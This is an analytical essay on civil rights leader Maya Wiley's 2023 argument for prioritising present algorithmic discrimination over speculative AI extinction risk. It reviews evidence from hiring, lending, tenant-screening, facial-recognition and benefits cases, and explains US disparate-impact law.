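# Maya Wiley's case for putting present algorithmic discrimination ahead of speculative AI risk

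## Maya Wiley, the 2023 debate on AI risk, and what she said in it

Maya Wiley is an American civil rights lawyer and the president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which brings together over 240 national organisations in one coalition. In the US debate over artificial intelligence that intensified in 2023, she has argued that policy should start from the discrimination that automated systems already cause in hiring, lending, housing, policing and public benefits. Others in that debate, including the heads of several AI companies, warned that advanced AI might end civilisation. It is not obvious how far Wiley disagreed with them, because most of what she said in 2023 consists of short remarks to reporters and one piece of Senate testimony on a different subject.

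According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's speaker biography, *Maya Wiley*, she worked as a litigator for the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, and co-founded the Center for Social Inclusion, a policy advocacy group. She was the first Black woman to serve as Counsel to the Mayor of New York City, according to LULAC's *Maya Wiley*, and later chaired the city's Civilian Complaint Review Board, which oversees the police. She has led the Leadership Conference since May 2022, and by September 2023 she was also a professor at the University of the District of Columbia's law school.

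The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights dates from the civil rights era. One of its founders, the union leader A. Philip Randolph, spoke at the 1963 March on Washington. In September 2023 the coalition and its sister organisation, the Leadership Conference Education Fund, launched the Center for Civil Rights and Technology. Its job is to use advocacy, public education and meetings to make civil rights a core issue whenever governments write rules for AI. The Leadership Conference named Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, as senior adviser to the Center. The Center was still active in May 2026, when Wiley opened its annual convening, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*.

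An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes a decision about a person, such as whether to interview them, lend or rent to them, arrest them, or pay them a benefit. Algorithmic discrimination is worse treatment or outcomes that such a system produces for a legally protected group. In US law, disparate impact is discrimination that a plaintiff can establish by showing that a practice has an unjustified unequal effect, without proving intent. Present harms are injuries that AI systems already cause to identifiable people. Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

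### The debate she entered

By the spring after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the most prominent warnings about AI concerned its most extreme risks. In March 2023, Elon Musk, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and others signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The statement proposed no policy and did not mention discrimination.

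Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had promised nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, and the first took place on 13 September 2023. Miller (2023) recorded in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* that more than 65 senators came but could not ask questions. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice before Schumer and Republican senator Mike Rounds led a discussion.

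Accounts differ on how many guests there were. Cecilia Kang, reporting for the New York Times, counted 22 invitations. Miller gives the same figure, as does Seddiq in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, a preview for Bloomberg Government. The podcast host Tammy Haddad, who interviewed Wiley two days later, put it at 24. The lower figure fits the known names better. CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, used news accounts to compile an alphabetical list of nineteen people, from Sam Altman of OpenAI to Meredith Stiehm, the president of a screenwriters' union. Adding Wiley, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the head of the teachers' union, all of whom attended, brings the total to 22. The higher figure may include people who accompanied an invited guest or stood in for one. The Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*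 (2023), for instance, describes both Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin as invited speakers, but only Harris is on the list. Seddiq also reported that some executives planned to hand over to deputies after lunch.

Of those 22 people, twelve ran, had run or had co-founded technology companies, and two more led industry associations (for aerospace and for film). Three led unions, and three came from research or from nonprofits that study technology. The other two led civil rights organisations: Wiley and Janet Murguía of UnidosUS, the Latino civil rights group. Haddad describes Wiley as one of only four advocates, which is a little low if union leaders count as advocates, but industry had well over half the seats either way. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, put the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion, according to *Chuck Schumer says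 he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Senators of both parties also objected to holding the meeting behind closed doors.

Musk warned of "civilizational risk", Grisales (2023) reported for NPR in *Top tech CEOs discuss future of AI on Capitol Hill*. A person in the room told Kang that Musk had said, "If someone takes us out as a civilization, all bets are off." Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also raised existential risk. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies algorithmic bias and was the only academic Schumer had invited, replied by questioning the safety of self-driving cars. She named Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that was made by Musk's company Tesla and was under scrutiny after the deaths of some drivers. Musk did not respond, according to Kang's source.

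Raji's example to Musk was car crashes, not bias, so "bias versus extinction" is a poor description of their exchange. Crashes already had victims, and they can harm anyone in or near the car. Raji was contrasting harms that have victims now with harms that don't yet, which is a broader contrast than the one between discrimination and everything else. In her public remarks, Wiley moves between the two contrasts.

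### Wiley's statements, July to November 2023

The first came in July, after Vice President Kamala Harris met ten consumer, labour and civil rights leaders. Those present described older people whom scammers had targeted with AI, women who lost job interviews to a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers whose automated trackers pushed them to skip breaks, according to The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris’s Meeting* (2023). Only the second example is algorithmic discrimination in the strict sense. Afterwards Wiley spoke to theGrio, a Black news site, and Skadden Fellowships' *Maya Wiley Urges Vice President Harris to Protect against Discriminatory AI* quotes her remarks. She said the technology could widen racial, income and gender gaps. She wanted companies to find and prevent problems early, because her side would "rather prevent people from being harmed than litigate after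 they are."

Wiley is a litigator, and civil rights law mostly works after the fact, when a person who has been injured sues. Her last remark asked for earlier action, which already involves acting on harms that have not happened yet.

Before the September forum, Wiley told Seddiq that the tech sector could not set the guardrails alone and had to hear from those "on the receiving end" of the technology. She gave her fullest account of the forum in an interview with CNN (2023) on 14 September, the morning after it. She began by praising the senators and confirmed Schumer's report that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should help regulate AI. She considered the purpose of that regulation unsettled, and described a "power differential" in the room between those focused on people and companies focused on competition.

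Wiley then turned to Musk, who by her account had said not to worry about self-driving cars and to worry about the end of civilisation. (She has Musk raising the cars himself, whereas Kang reports that Raji brought them up in reply to him.) She responded, "Well, you know, okay, none of us want to live in Terminator world," and added a jab about Musk's satellites. She then recounted Raji as saying that AI raised very serious concerns about hurting people, and that these did include self-driving cars. Wiley called this a really important kind of conversation and wanted more of it with the public.

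Wiley's only comment on long-term risk in the interview was the Terminator sentence. Comparing the worry to a film is dismissive in tone, but she granted that the outcome would be bad before changing the subject. She did not call it impossible or remote, or say that legislators should delay addressing it.

The rest of the interview was about discrimination. Wiley said AI models run on data "scraped from an unequal discriminatory society" and gave facial recognition as an example. Police often take biometric data from people they stop and arrest, including people prosecutors never charge, so people of color end up in the data "in a particular kind of way". She complained that many guests who said they favoured regulation also warned against the European Union's version of it.

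Wiley returned to Musk on the Washington AI Network podcast of 15 September. *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference* (Haddad, 2023) summarises the episode, saying that she "sounded alarm bells" about dangers that begin with the models and the humans who create them. It also says she commented on Musk grabbing "the headlines and sound bites" with his prediction while ignoring other ways AI is dangerous and already affects people's lives. Most of this is the producers' paraphrase, so it is limited evidence of what she said. As reported, her complaint was that Musk took up the attention and left out other dangers, which can be true whether or not his prediction is sound.

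#### The election testimony

On 27 September Wiley testified to the Senate Rules Committee on AI and elections. The testimony is her longest text of the year, and much of it is about what could happen. *Testimony of Maya Wiley Before the U.S. Senate* (Wiley, 2023) also cites past disinformation, and its oldest examples needed no generative AI. Russian operatives singled out African Americans in 2016 to suppress their votes, and Facebook ads in 2020 told Latino and Asian communities in Chicago that Joe Biden was a communist. The testimony then cites fakes from 2023, such as a political committee's advertisement in Iowa with an AI imitation of Donald Trump's voice, and a fabricated video in which a candidate for mayor of Chicago seemed to play down police killings. A fake clip of President Biden announcing a military draft led to a misleading post with more than eight million views.

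Wiley then turned to the 2024 election. She wrote that false narratives from earlier cycles were "certain to come up again" and that AI had the potential to "turbocharge" their volume and spread. This was a forecast, based on a documented pattern and a more powerful tool. The 2016 and 2020 cases show who disinformation tends to target, and the 2023 cases show that campaigns and pranksters had started using the new tools, but none of them shows AI keeping anyone from voting. Wiley expected the harm within about fourteen months and asked Congress to legislate before it happened.

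Two other witnesses attacked this step in the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023). Neil Chilson, of the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, saw no reason to think AI would change the ratio of truth to deception in politics, because liars already had cheap tools and were limited by distribution. Ari Cohn of TechFreedom, which campaigns for free speech and against heavy regulation, contrasted the long record of ordinary doctored media with "relatively speculative fears about AI". He cited a study that found political deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) no more credible than other manipulated material.

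Wiley answered with a RAND study of more than 2,500 people in which, by her account, between about a third and a half believed a deepfake was real, and repeated exposure made matters worse. The two findings are compatible, because deepfakes can fool many people without fooling more than a well-edited conventional fake would. Neither study shows whether deepfakes would change votes. When the committee's chair, Amy Klobuchar, asked whether AI posed at least some risk to elections, all the witnesses nodded, so they disagreed only about how much action a plausible forecast justifies. At this hearing, Wiley was the one defending action against a danger that her opponents called speculative.

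#### Harris's London speech and the "counterweight"

The last statement of the year concerned a speech that Vice President Harris gave at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day the British government opened its international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Burland (2023) printed the full text in *Vice President Harris Gives Major Speech On AI In London*. Harris began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which people ordinarily call "existential threats" because they could endanger humanity's existence. She said that these threats were profound and demanded global action.

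She then said that other threats were already causing harm and, to many people, "also feel existential". She asked whether the threat is not existential for an older man thrown off his health plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, or a democracy flooded with disinformation. She concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

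Harris's redefinition changes whose existence is at stake. "Existential" usually refers to the survival of the species, but she also applied it to one person's life as they have known it and to a form of government. As a definition, this blurs a useful distinction, since losing health cover is a far smaller catastrophe than extinction. But her practical conclusion, that AI safety should cover both kinds of threat, doesn't depend on the redefinition, and she put neither kind first. Her two examples of existential threats in the usual sense both involved people misusing AI. She did not mention loss of human control, which the usual definition also includes.

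Wiley welcomed the speech in the New York Times. Skadden Fellowships' *Maya Wiley Raises Civil Rights Concerns to Biden-Harris Administration over Harmful A.I*, which summarises the article, reports that she called the speech a "counterweight" to big tech interests and others who downplayed the related risks, and said of Harris: "She's got real people who are the wind in her sails on this." The summary does not describe the speech as a counterweight to people warning of extinction. The speech itself called extinction-level threats profound, so Wiley's praise for it is weak evidence that she thought them unimportant.

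### The argument, premise by premise

Neither the CNN interview nor the written testimony nor any of the quoted remarks above contains a sentence in which Wiley ranks long-term risk below present discrimination. The ranking is an inference from what she chose to talk about, and from her irritation with Musk. Laid out in order, with her own claims kept apart from what a reader has to supply, the argument goes like this:

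1. AI systems in use today already hurt people, and they hurt some groups more than others. (Stated, on CNN.)
2. A main cause is data that carry over the inequality of the society they come from. (Stated, on CNN.)
3. Preventing harm is better than suing over it afterwards. (Stated in July; she told the September forum much the same.)
4. Companies will not prevent these harms adequately on their own, so government must act. (Stated most firmly about social media companies, at the Senate hearing; more mildly about the tech sector as a whole.)
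5. The people on the receiving end should help to decide what the rules are for. (Stated, before the forum and on CNN.)
6. Predictions of the end of civilisation draw attention away from present harms. (Partly stated: the podcast summary reports the complaint about Musk. The general claim is a reconstruction.)
7. When legislators' time is limited, harms with a documented record should come before dangers without one. (Reconstructed.)
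8. So US policy on AI should start from the discrimination that automated systems already cause. (Her evident position; as a ranking over long-term risk, reconstructed.)

Someone deeply worried about extinction could accept all of the first five premises, which support regulating discriminatory systems now but don't establish what should come second. Only premises 6 and 7 rank the priorities, and they are the two that Wiley never set out in full.

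Wiley's testimony also touches on another argument for putting present discrimination first, which is that the same safeguards (testing, transparency, someone to answer for the result) protect against more than one danger. She wrote that dealing with the "more significant issues of discrimination and bias" through an accountability framework would go a long way toward dealing with disinformation. This is a rare explicit ranking in her own words, but it places discrimination above election disinformation, not speculative AI risk. Others have extended the argument to long-term risks. Okezue Bell, president of the nonprofit Fidutam, told Miller that many speakers at Schumer's eighth forum, held in December 2023 on "doomsday scenarios", argued that tackling near-term problems would help to head off later ones. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, the Center's vice president, said something similar at the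 2026 convening, where she described guardrails built now as the way to avoid the dystopian future. Wiley's 2023 statements do not extend the argument that far.

Wiley could hold a version of Premise 7 which says that a forecast deserves attention in proportion to how closely it extends a record of actual harm. Voter suppression aimed at Black Americans has a long record, and AI-made disinformation aimed at the same voters would be a short step from it. On this reading, "present" in "present harms" means "documented", and she would distinguish predictions that have a track record from those that don't. The bluntest version of the premise, that law should deal with harms that have happened and leave predictions alone, would rule out a good part of her own election testimony, as well as her preference in July for prevention over lawsuits.

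## How automated decisions discriminate, and the evidence in five fields

Wiley's first two premises are factual claims that AI already hurts some groups more than others and that unequal data are a main cause. Her coalition, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, has since explained the causes more fully than she did on CNN. Its *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), sent with 29 other groups on 16 July 2026, lists six ways a system can come to discriminate.

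### Six routes to discrimination

A system can discriminate because its developer trained it on limited data. Facial recognition software trained mostly on white faces, for example, will be worse at telling other faces apart. Even plentiful data can be biased. Redlining, the old practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, held down house prices there, so a valuation system trained on those prices will reproduce the low values.

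Even sound data can lead to discrimination if developers weight or label them badly. The letter's example of biased weighting is a hiring system that rejects a strong applicant for lacking a quality that was only "nice to have". Its example of biased labelling is a system that marks applicants as "qualified" only when they resemble past hires, in a company whose past hires were mostly white. Once a system is in use, its output can become its next input, which creates a feedback loop. Someone can also apply a system where it doesn't fit, such as by using software trained on city data to manage a rural electricity grid.

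Some of the letter's examples, as described, do not establish discrimination. Overvaluing a "nice to have" quality is bad hiring, but it is discriminatory only if the quality is rarer in some protected group. Rural households are not a protected group.

A harder case is one in which nobody has made a mistake. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues imagine a lender whose model is never given an applicant's race. The model learns that people who shop at certain retailers, bank at certain banks or live in certain census tracts default more often. Those facts predict default partly because segregation and unequal inherited wealth have tied them to race. The letter's redlining example is close to this case, but "biased data" suggests a fault in the records, which may be accurate here. Wiley's phrase on CNN about an "unequal discriminatory society" fits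 better because it places the fault in society.

### A feedback loop in numbers

The letter's example of a feedback loop is predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen and sends patrols there. Suppose two districts have 1,000 offences a year each but, for historical reasons, 60 officers patrol district A and 40 patrol district B. If each officer records five offences a year, the police will record 300 offences in district A and 200 in district B, even though the same number occurred in each.

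Whether the imbalance lasts depends on how the software uses those records. If it assigns officers in proportion to recorded crime, district A gets 60% of them again, and the imbalance stays the same. If it moves five more officers each year to whichever district has more recorded crime, the imbalance grows. But if victims also report 250 offences a year in each district, wherever the patrols are, district A has 550 of 1,000 recorded offences under the proportional rule. It therefore gets 55 officers the next year, and the gap halves every year after that.

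| Year | A's share of officers, proportional rule | A's share, five officers moved each year | A's share, proportional rule with victims' reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 60% | 75% | 51.25% |

In the middle column, district A has three times the recorded crime of district B by year 4, although offending is the same in both. The letter describes this version, in which police activity looks like rising crime and draws in more police. The arithmetic shows that such a loop is possible and is most dangerous for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession, but not how many police forces have a loop like this.

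### What counts as evidence

Claims that AI discriminates often mix three kinds of finding. A court may rule that a system broke discrimination law. A researcher may measure unequal outcomes between groups, which can be lawful if the company has a good enough justification. Or a system may be wrong about people, often poor people, without treating one protected group worse than another. None of the lawsuits below has yet produced a ruling that an algorithm discriminated.

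### Hiring

The largest hiring study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The data came from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by having them play online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database, so applicants who played like existing staff scored well. The models recommended about 58% of applicants for the average position, and employers typically rejected the others without human review.

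US regulators divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant can prompt an investigation. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes easily. But the federal guidelines apply to each job separately, so the researchers tested each position. About one in ten of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants failed the test, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. For white applicants, 0.5% of positions failed.

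This happened even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, and the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race. If the failing positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have got through. About 60% of applicants did not give their race, so the researchers expect this is an undercount. They did not test whether the games predict performance at work, which would matter to a company's legal defence. The result is strong evidence of unequal outcomes but does not establish whether they were unlawful.

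The best-known lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says that he sent over 100 applications to employers that screened candidates with Workday's AI, and that all of them failed. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported, drawing on Reuters, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. The plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so copies their biases, which Workday disputes. The court threw out the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim proceed.

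In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test for this step as a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have joined. HR Dive (2026) reported that in March 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, but dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because the plaintiff had not explained how the software put them at a disadvantage. The plaintiffs have since amended that claim.

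Workday asked Lin on 10 November 2026 to break up the age group and refuse a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants describe the same rejection or silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on the disputed features as from the 112 that had. The second argument would be awkward for the plaintiffs if it holds up. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. By the plaintiffs' own figures, Workday's system took in more than 356 million applications in 2024 and employers made 27 million offers through it, about one for every 13 applications. Rejection is the normal result of applying, so a rejected applicant can't tell from the outcome alone whether an algorithm was to blame.

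### Lending

In mortgage lending, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared borrowers who posed the same credit risk. They could do this because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, take over the default risk on many US mortgages, and a federal agency insures many others. Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly higher interest rates, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The researchers estimated the extra cost at over $450 million a year. This total covers all kinds of lenders, so it does not measure the harm done by algorithms.

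*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), a newer audit of a fully automated lender, found partly opposite results. It examined 79,251 personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. If a lender prices risk accurately, it should earn about the same return from every group, and a higher return from one group suggests that the lender is overcharging that group. The lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men.

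On this measure, the platform gave Black borrowers relatively good terms and women relatively bad ones. The researchers traced the gaps in part to errors in the underwriting, which underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Adding race and gender to the model would correct these errors, but fair lending law forbids it. The profit test covers only loans the platform made, so it can't show whether the platform wrongly turned people down. Still, the audit is a reason not to assume which group an algorithm will hurt.

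### Housing

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in spring 2021. The management company turned her down because of a score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company. She sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it could not "override the outcome of the Tenant Screening", according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

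Louis and others sued in 2022, arguing that the score counted credit history, including debts unrelated to renting, but ignored housing vouchers. Cohen Milstein, the plaintiffs' law firm, reports in *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al* that the median credit score in October 2021 was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Through vouchers, public authorities pay over 73% of a holder's rent on average, so a landlord relies on the tenant's own credit for only about a quarter of the rent.

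SafeRent argued that it had made no decisions, since landlords chose their tenants. In July 2023 the judge let the housing discrimination claims go ahead anyway. The parties settled for $2.275 million, and the judge approved the deal in November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that for five years SafeRent may not provide scores for applicants who use vouchers. SafeRent admitted no fault. The plaintiffs' account of the mechanism is persuasive, but the case settled before a trial could test how large the racial gap in scores was or whether SafeRent could justify it.

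### Policing

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and young daughters in January 2020. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to someone who stole watches from a shop in 2018. According to Metro Times, the police had two blurry surveillance photos and held him for 30 hours. The city agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

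The settlement also bars Detroit police from arresting anyone based solely on a facial recognition result and requires an audit of cases since 2017, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*. Biometric Update found that the department's facial recognition searches fell from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, and fell again in 2024.

All three people Detroit is known to have wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match were Black. This is weak evidence of bias because about 77% of the city's residents are Black, so three residents picked at random would all be Black nearly half the time. The national record is harder to explain by chance. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine such arrests in the US by March 2026, mostly of Black people,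 who make up about one in seven Americans. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail. A longer list in Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* has fifteen people, including Robert Dillon, who is white, but most of the others were Black. Higher error rates for darker-skinned people are one likely cause. Police may also search for Black suspects more often, which would produce more false matches of Black people even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

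These lawsuits have mostly relied on the right not to be arrested without good reason, which protects everyone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a bad cheque that someone else presented. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio can win without showing that the software works worse for any particular group.

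### Public benefits

The letter claims that AI systems have wrongly ended payments to people with disabilities, but its only reference for this is an article on tenant screening. Better evidence about automated benefits decisions comes from Michigan, where the unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud from 2013 to 2015. For much of that time, the system issued findings of fraud without any human review. The agency later rechecked about 22,000 of those findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. By then, the state had demanded repayment and heavy penalties from people who had not committed fraud. In 2022, it agreed to a $20 million settlement.

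MiDAS may have done more damage than any other system described here, but nothing in that record shows discrimination. The false accusations fell on unemployed people in general, who are not a protected group. The Arkansas case is closer to the letter's claim. In 2016 the state's home-care programme began using an algorithm to set disabled and older people's hours of help, and many lost hours they relied on. Lawyers for some of them found mistakes in the software, including in how it handled cerebral palsy. Disability is a protected characteristic, but everyone in the programme was disabled or frail, so the cuts don't show the state treating disabled people worse than others. They do show a badly made system hurting people who had few means of fighting it. The two cases support Wiley's claim of harm better than her claim that some groups suffer more of it.

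### Compared with human decisions

Loan officers, recruiters and police were biased long before they had software, and an algorithm might be less biased than they are. Mortgage lending offers the most direct comparison. A draft of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) found that algorithms discriminated less on price than face-to-face lenders did. It also estimated that discrimination had led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, and found that online "fintech" lenders did not discriminate in approvals.

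The version published in 2022 is more cautious. Fintech lenders' racial gaps in interest rates were about as large as other lenders' on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on federally insured mortgages from 2009 to 2015 and on federally insured refinancing in 2018 and 2019. So automation made pricing fairer in some parts of the market and made little difference in another.

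Hiring is harder to compare. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. This figure isn't comparable to the one in ten positions that failed at pymetrics, because Kline's team gave equally appealing applications different names, whereas the pymetrics applicants played the games differently. Some of the employers in Kline's study probably used algorithms as well.

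Bommasani and colleagues found one difference between people and software when they compared the two datasets. In Kline's data, an applicant's chance of being rejected by every employer was what independent decisions would produce, but at pymetrics it was higher. Of the people who applied to ten positions there, 4% were recommended for none. A prejudiced recruiter can reject someone at one company, but a vendor's models can make the same mistake about that person at many. The effect has limits, though. When the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. An applicant would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) also caution in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a quick analogy with single-crop farming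 doesn't establish that shared algorithms are bad.

That test would be impossible with human recruiters, since nobody can show the same 939 people to 495 recruiters and get repeatable answers. Bias is easier to find in an algorithm than in a person, provided someone is allowed to examine the algorithm.

In several of the cases above, though, a person and a program made the decision together. According to Osorio's complaint, his local police department's policy treated a facial recognition match only as a lead, and the detective failed to check it. A person answered Louis's appeal to her landlord but would not override the score. Software that is less biased than people on average can still do harm when the people using it stop checking its results.

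This objection doesn't refute Wiley's factual premises, which are only that these systems cause harm, not that they cause more harm than people do. The comparison with people matters more for deciding what the law should do, because a rule that drove mortgage lenders back to face-to-face decisions might leave some minority borrowers worse off.

### How widespread the harm is

Nobody knows how many people automated decisions have harmed through discrimination. The systems are common. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. But how many people a system scores is weak evidence of how many it treats unfairly. The July letter claims that AI decision systems "frequently" show bias against marginalised groups. The evidence above shows that some do, and that the harm can be serious, but it isn't enough to estimate how common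 the bias is.

One reason is that companies decide who may examine their systems. Pymetrics gave researchers access voluntarily, under a confidentiality agreement and for a limited time. The lender that Coots and colleagues audited gave them the data behind its decisions but withheld its risk scores, so they had to build a substitute model. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, tells employers to question vendors before buying AI tools, but warns that vendors "are unlikely to reveal many proprietary details" even to them. Her essay appears in Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues' *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection from the Leadership Conference's own technology center.

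The other reason is that records often leave out the characteristics that matter. The lender in that audit could not legally collect its applicants' race, so the platform estimated it from their surnames and addresses. In the Workday case, the company says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, although the largest claim is about age discrimination. Publishing more figures would not always help. Researchers at pymetrics had already released the company's selection rates by race, pooled across employers, and those showed nothing that would have prompted an investigation.

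## The laws Wiley asks for, and what has happened to them since 2023

Companies can decide who examines their systems because US law rarely requires them to give outsiders access. Wiley wants to change that. If unequal data are a main cause of algorithmic discrimination, a company can discriminate without intending or noticing it. A ban on deliberate discrimination will miss such cases, and a company that never checks its results can truthfully say it didn't know. In October 2023 she therefore asked for legislation "that takes into account unintentional, group based harms", according to The Leadership Conference's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step*.

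The fullest list of demands is in a July 2026 letter from her coalition, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, to the House Democrats' AI commission. The coalition wants Congress to require bias tests and audits, including independent ones, for systems that affect housing, employment, credit, education, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. It wants people to know when AI is shaping a decision about them, to have an accessible way to challenge that decision, and to be able to sue. It also wants the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to be able to enforce the law. Under its proposals, disparate-impact liability would cover both the developers who build a system and the deployers who use it, and Congress would not preempt (override) state AI laws. The letter also covers data privacy and retraining for workers.

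Each demand makes up for a weakness in another. A right to sue is of little use to an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her, and audits achieve little if nobody can act on the results. Private lawsuits matter most when the government doesn't want to enforce the law. Making developers liable rules out SafeRent's defence that landlords, not its software, made the decisions. The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* reports that the judge in the Workday case went some way towards this in July 2024, by ruling that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent.

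### How disparate impact works

The doctrine comes from a case about a power plant in North Carolina. Duke Power required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for every job above the lowest tier, and it introduced the tests on the day that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, took effect. Black applicants met these requirements at much lower rates, and neither the diploma nor the tests had anything to do with performance at the plant. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the requirements were illegal regardless of the company's intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, as Bains (2026) recounts in *When Machines Discriminate*, a report for the coalition's technology center.

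A case has three steps. Suppose an employer's automated screen passes 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B.

1. **Unequal effect.** The plaintiff must show that the screen causes a significant disparity. B's pass rate divided by A's is 0.67, well below the regulators' four-fifths guideline of 0.8. If the screen really gave both groups the same chance, a gap at least this large would turn up in only about six of every thousand such samples.
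2. **Necessity.** The employer must then prove that the screen is related to the job and serves a real business need. If people who pass do turn out to be better workers, the employer can usually keep it. Bains writes that companies acting in good faith rarely have trouble here.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The plaintiff can still win by showing that another method would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity. Suppose another version of the model predicts job performance equally well but passes 52 from A and 48 from B, a ratio of 0.92. An employer who insists on the first version should lose.

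The four-fifths guideline is only a rule of thumb. If each group had ten applicants, and six passed in one group and four in the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. With 10,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 60% and 57%, the ratio would be 0.95, well above four-fifths, yet chance could not plausibly explain the gap. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises computer scientists for confusing the rule with disparate impact.

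The third step matters more for software than it did for Duke Power's tests, because a developer can usually train many models that are about equally accurate and choose the one with the smallest disparity. But it can be hard to agree on which models count as equally accurate. Upstart, an online lender, let a civil rights law firm monitor its model after critics accused it of bias against graduates of historically Black colleges. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants less often and proposed changes that would narrow the gap. Upstart refused because the changes would make its predictions less accurate. The monitor considered the loss "so small as to not be meaningful" and predicted that a court would side with it.

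### Why intent is so hard to prove

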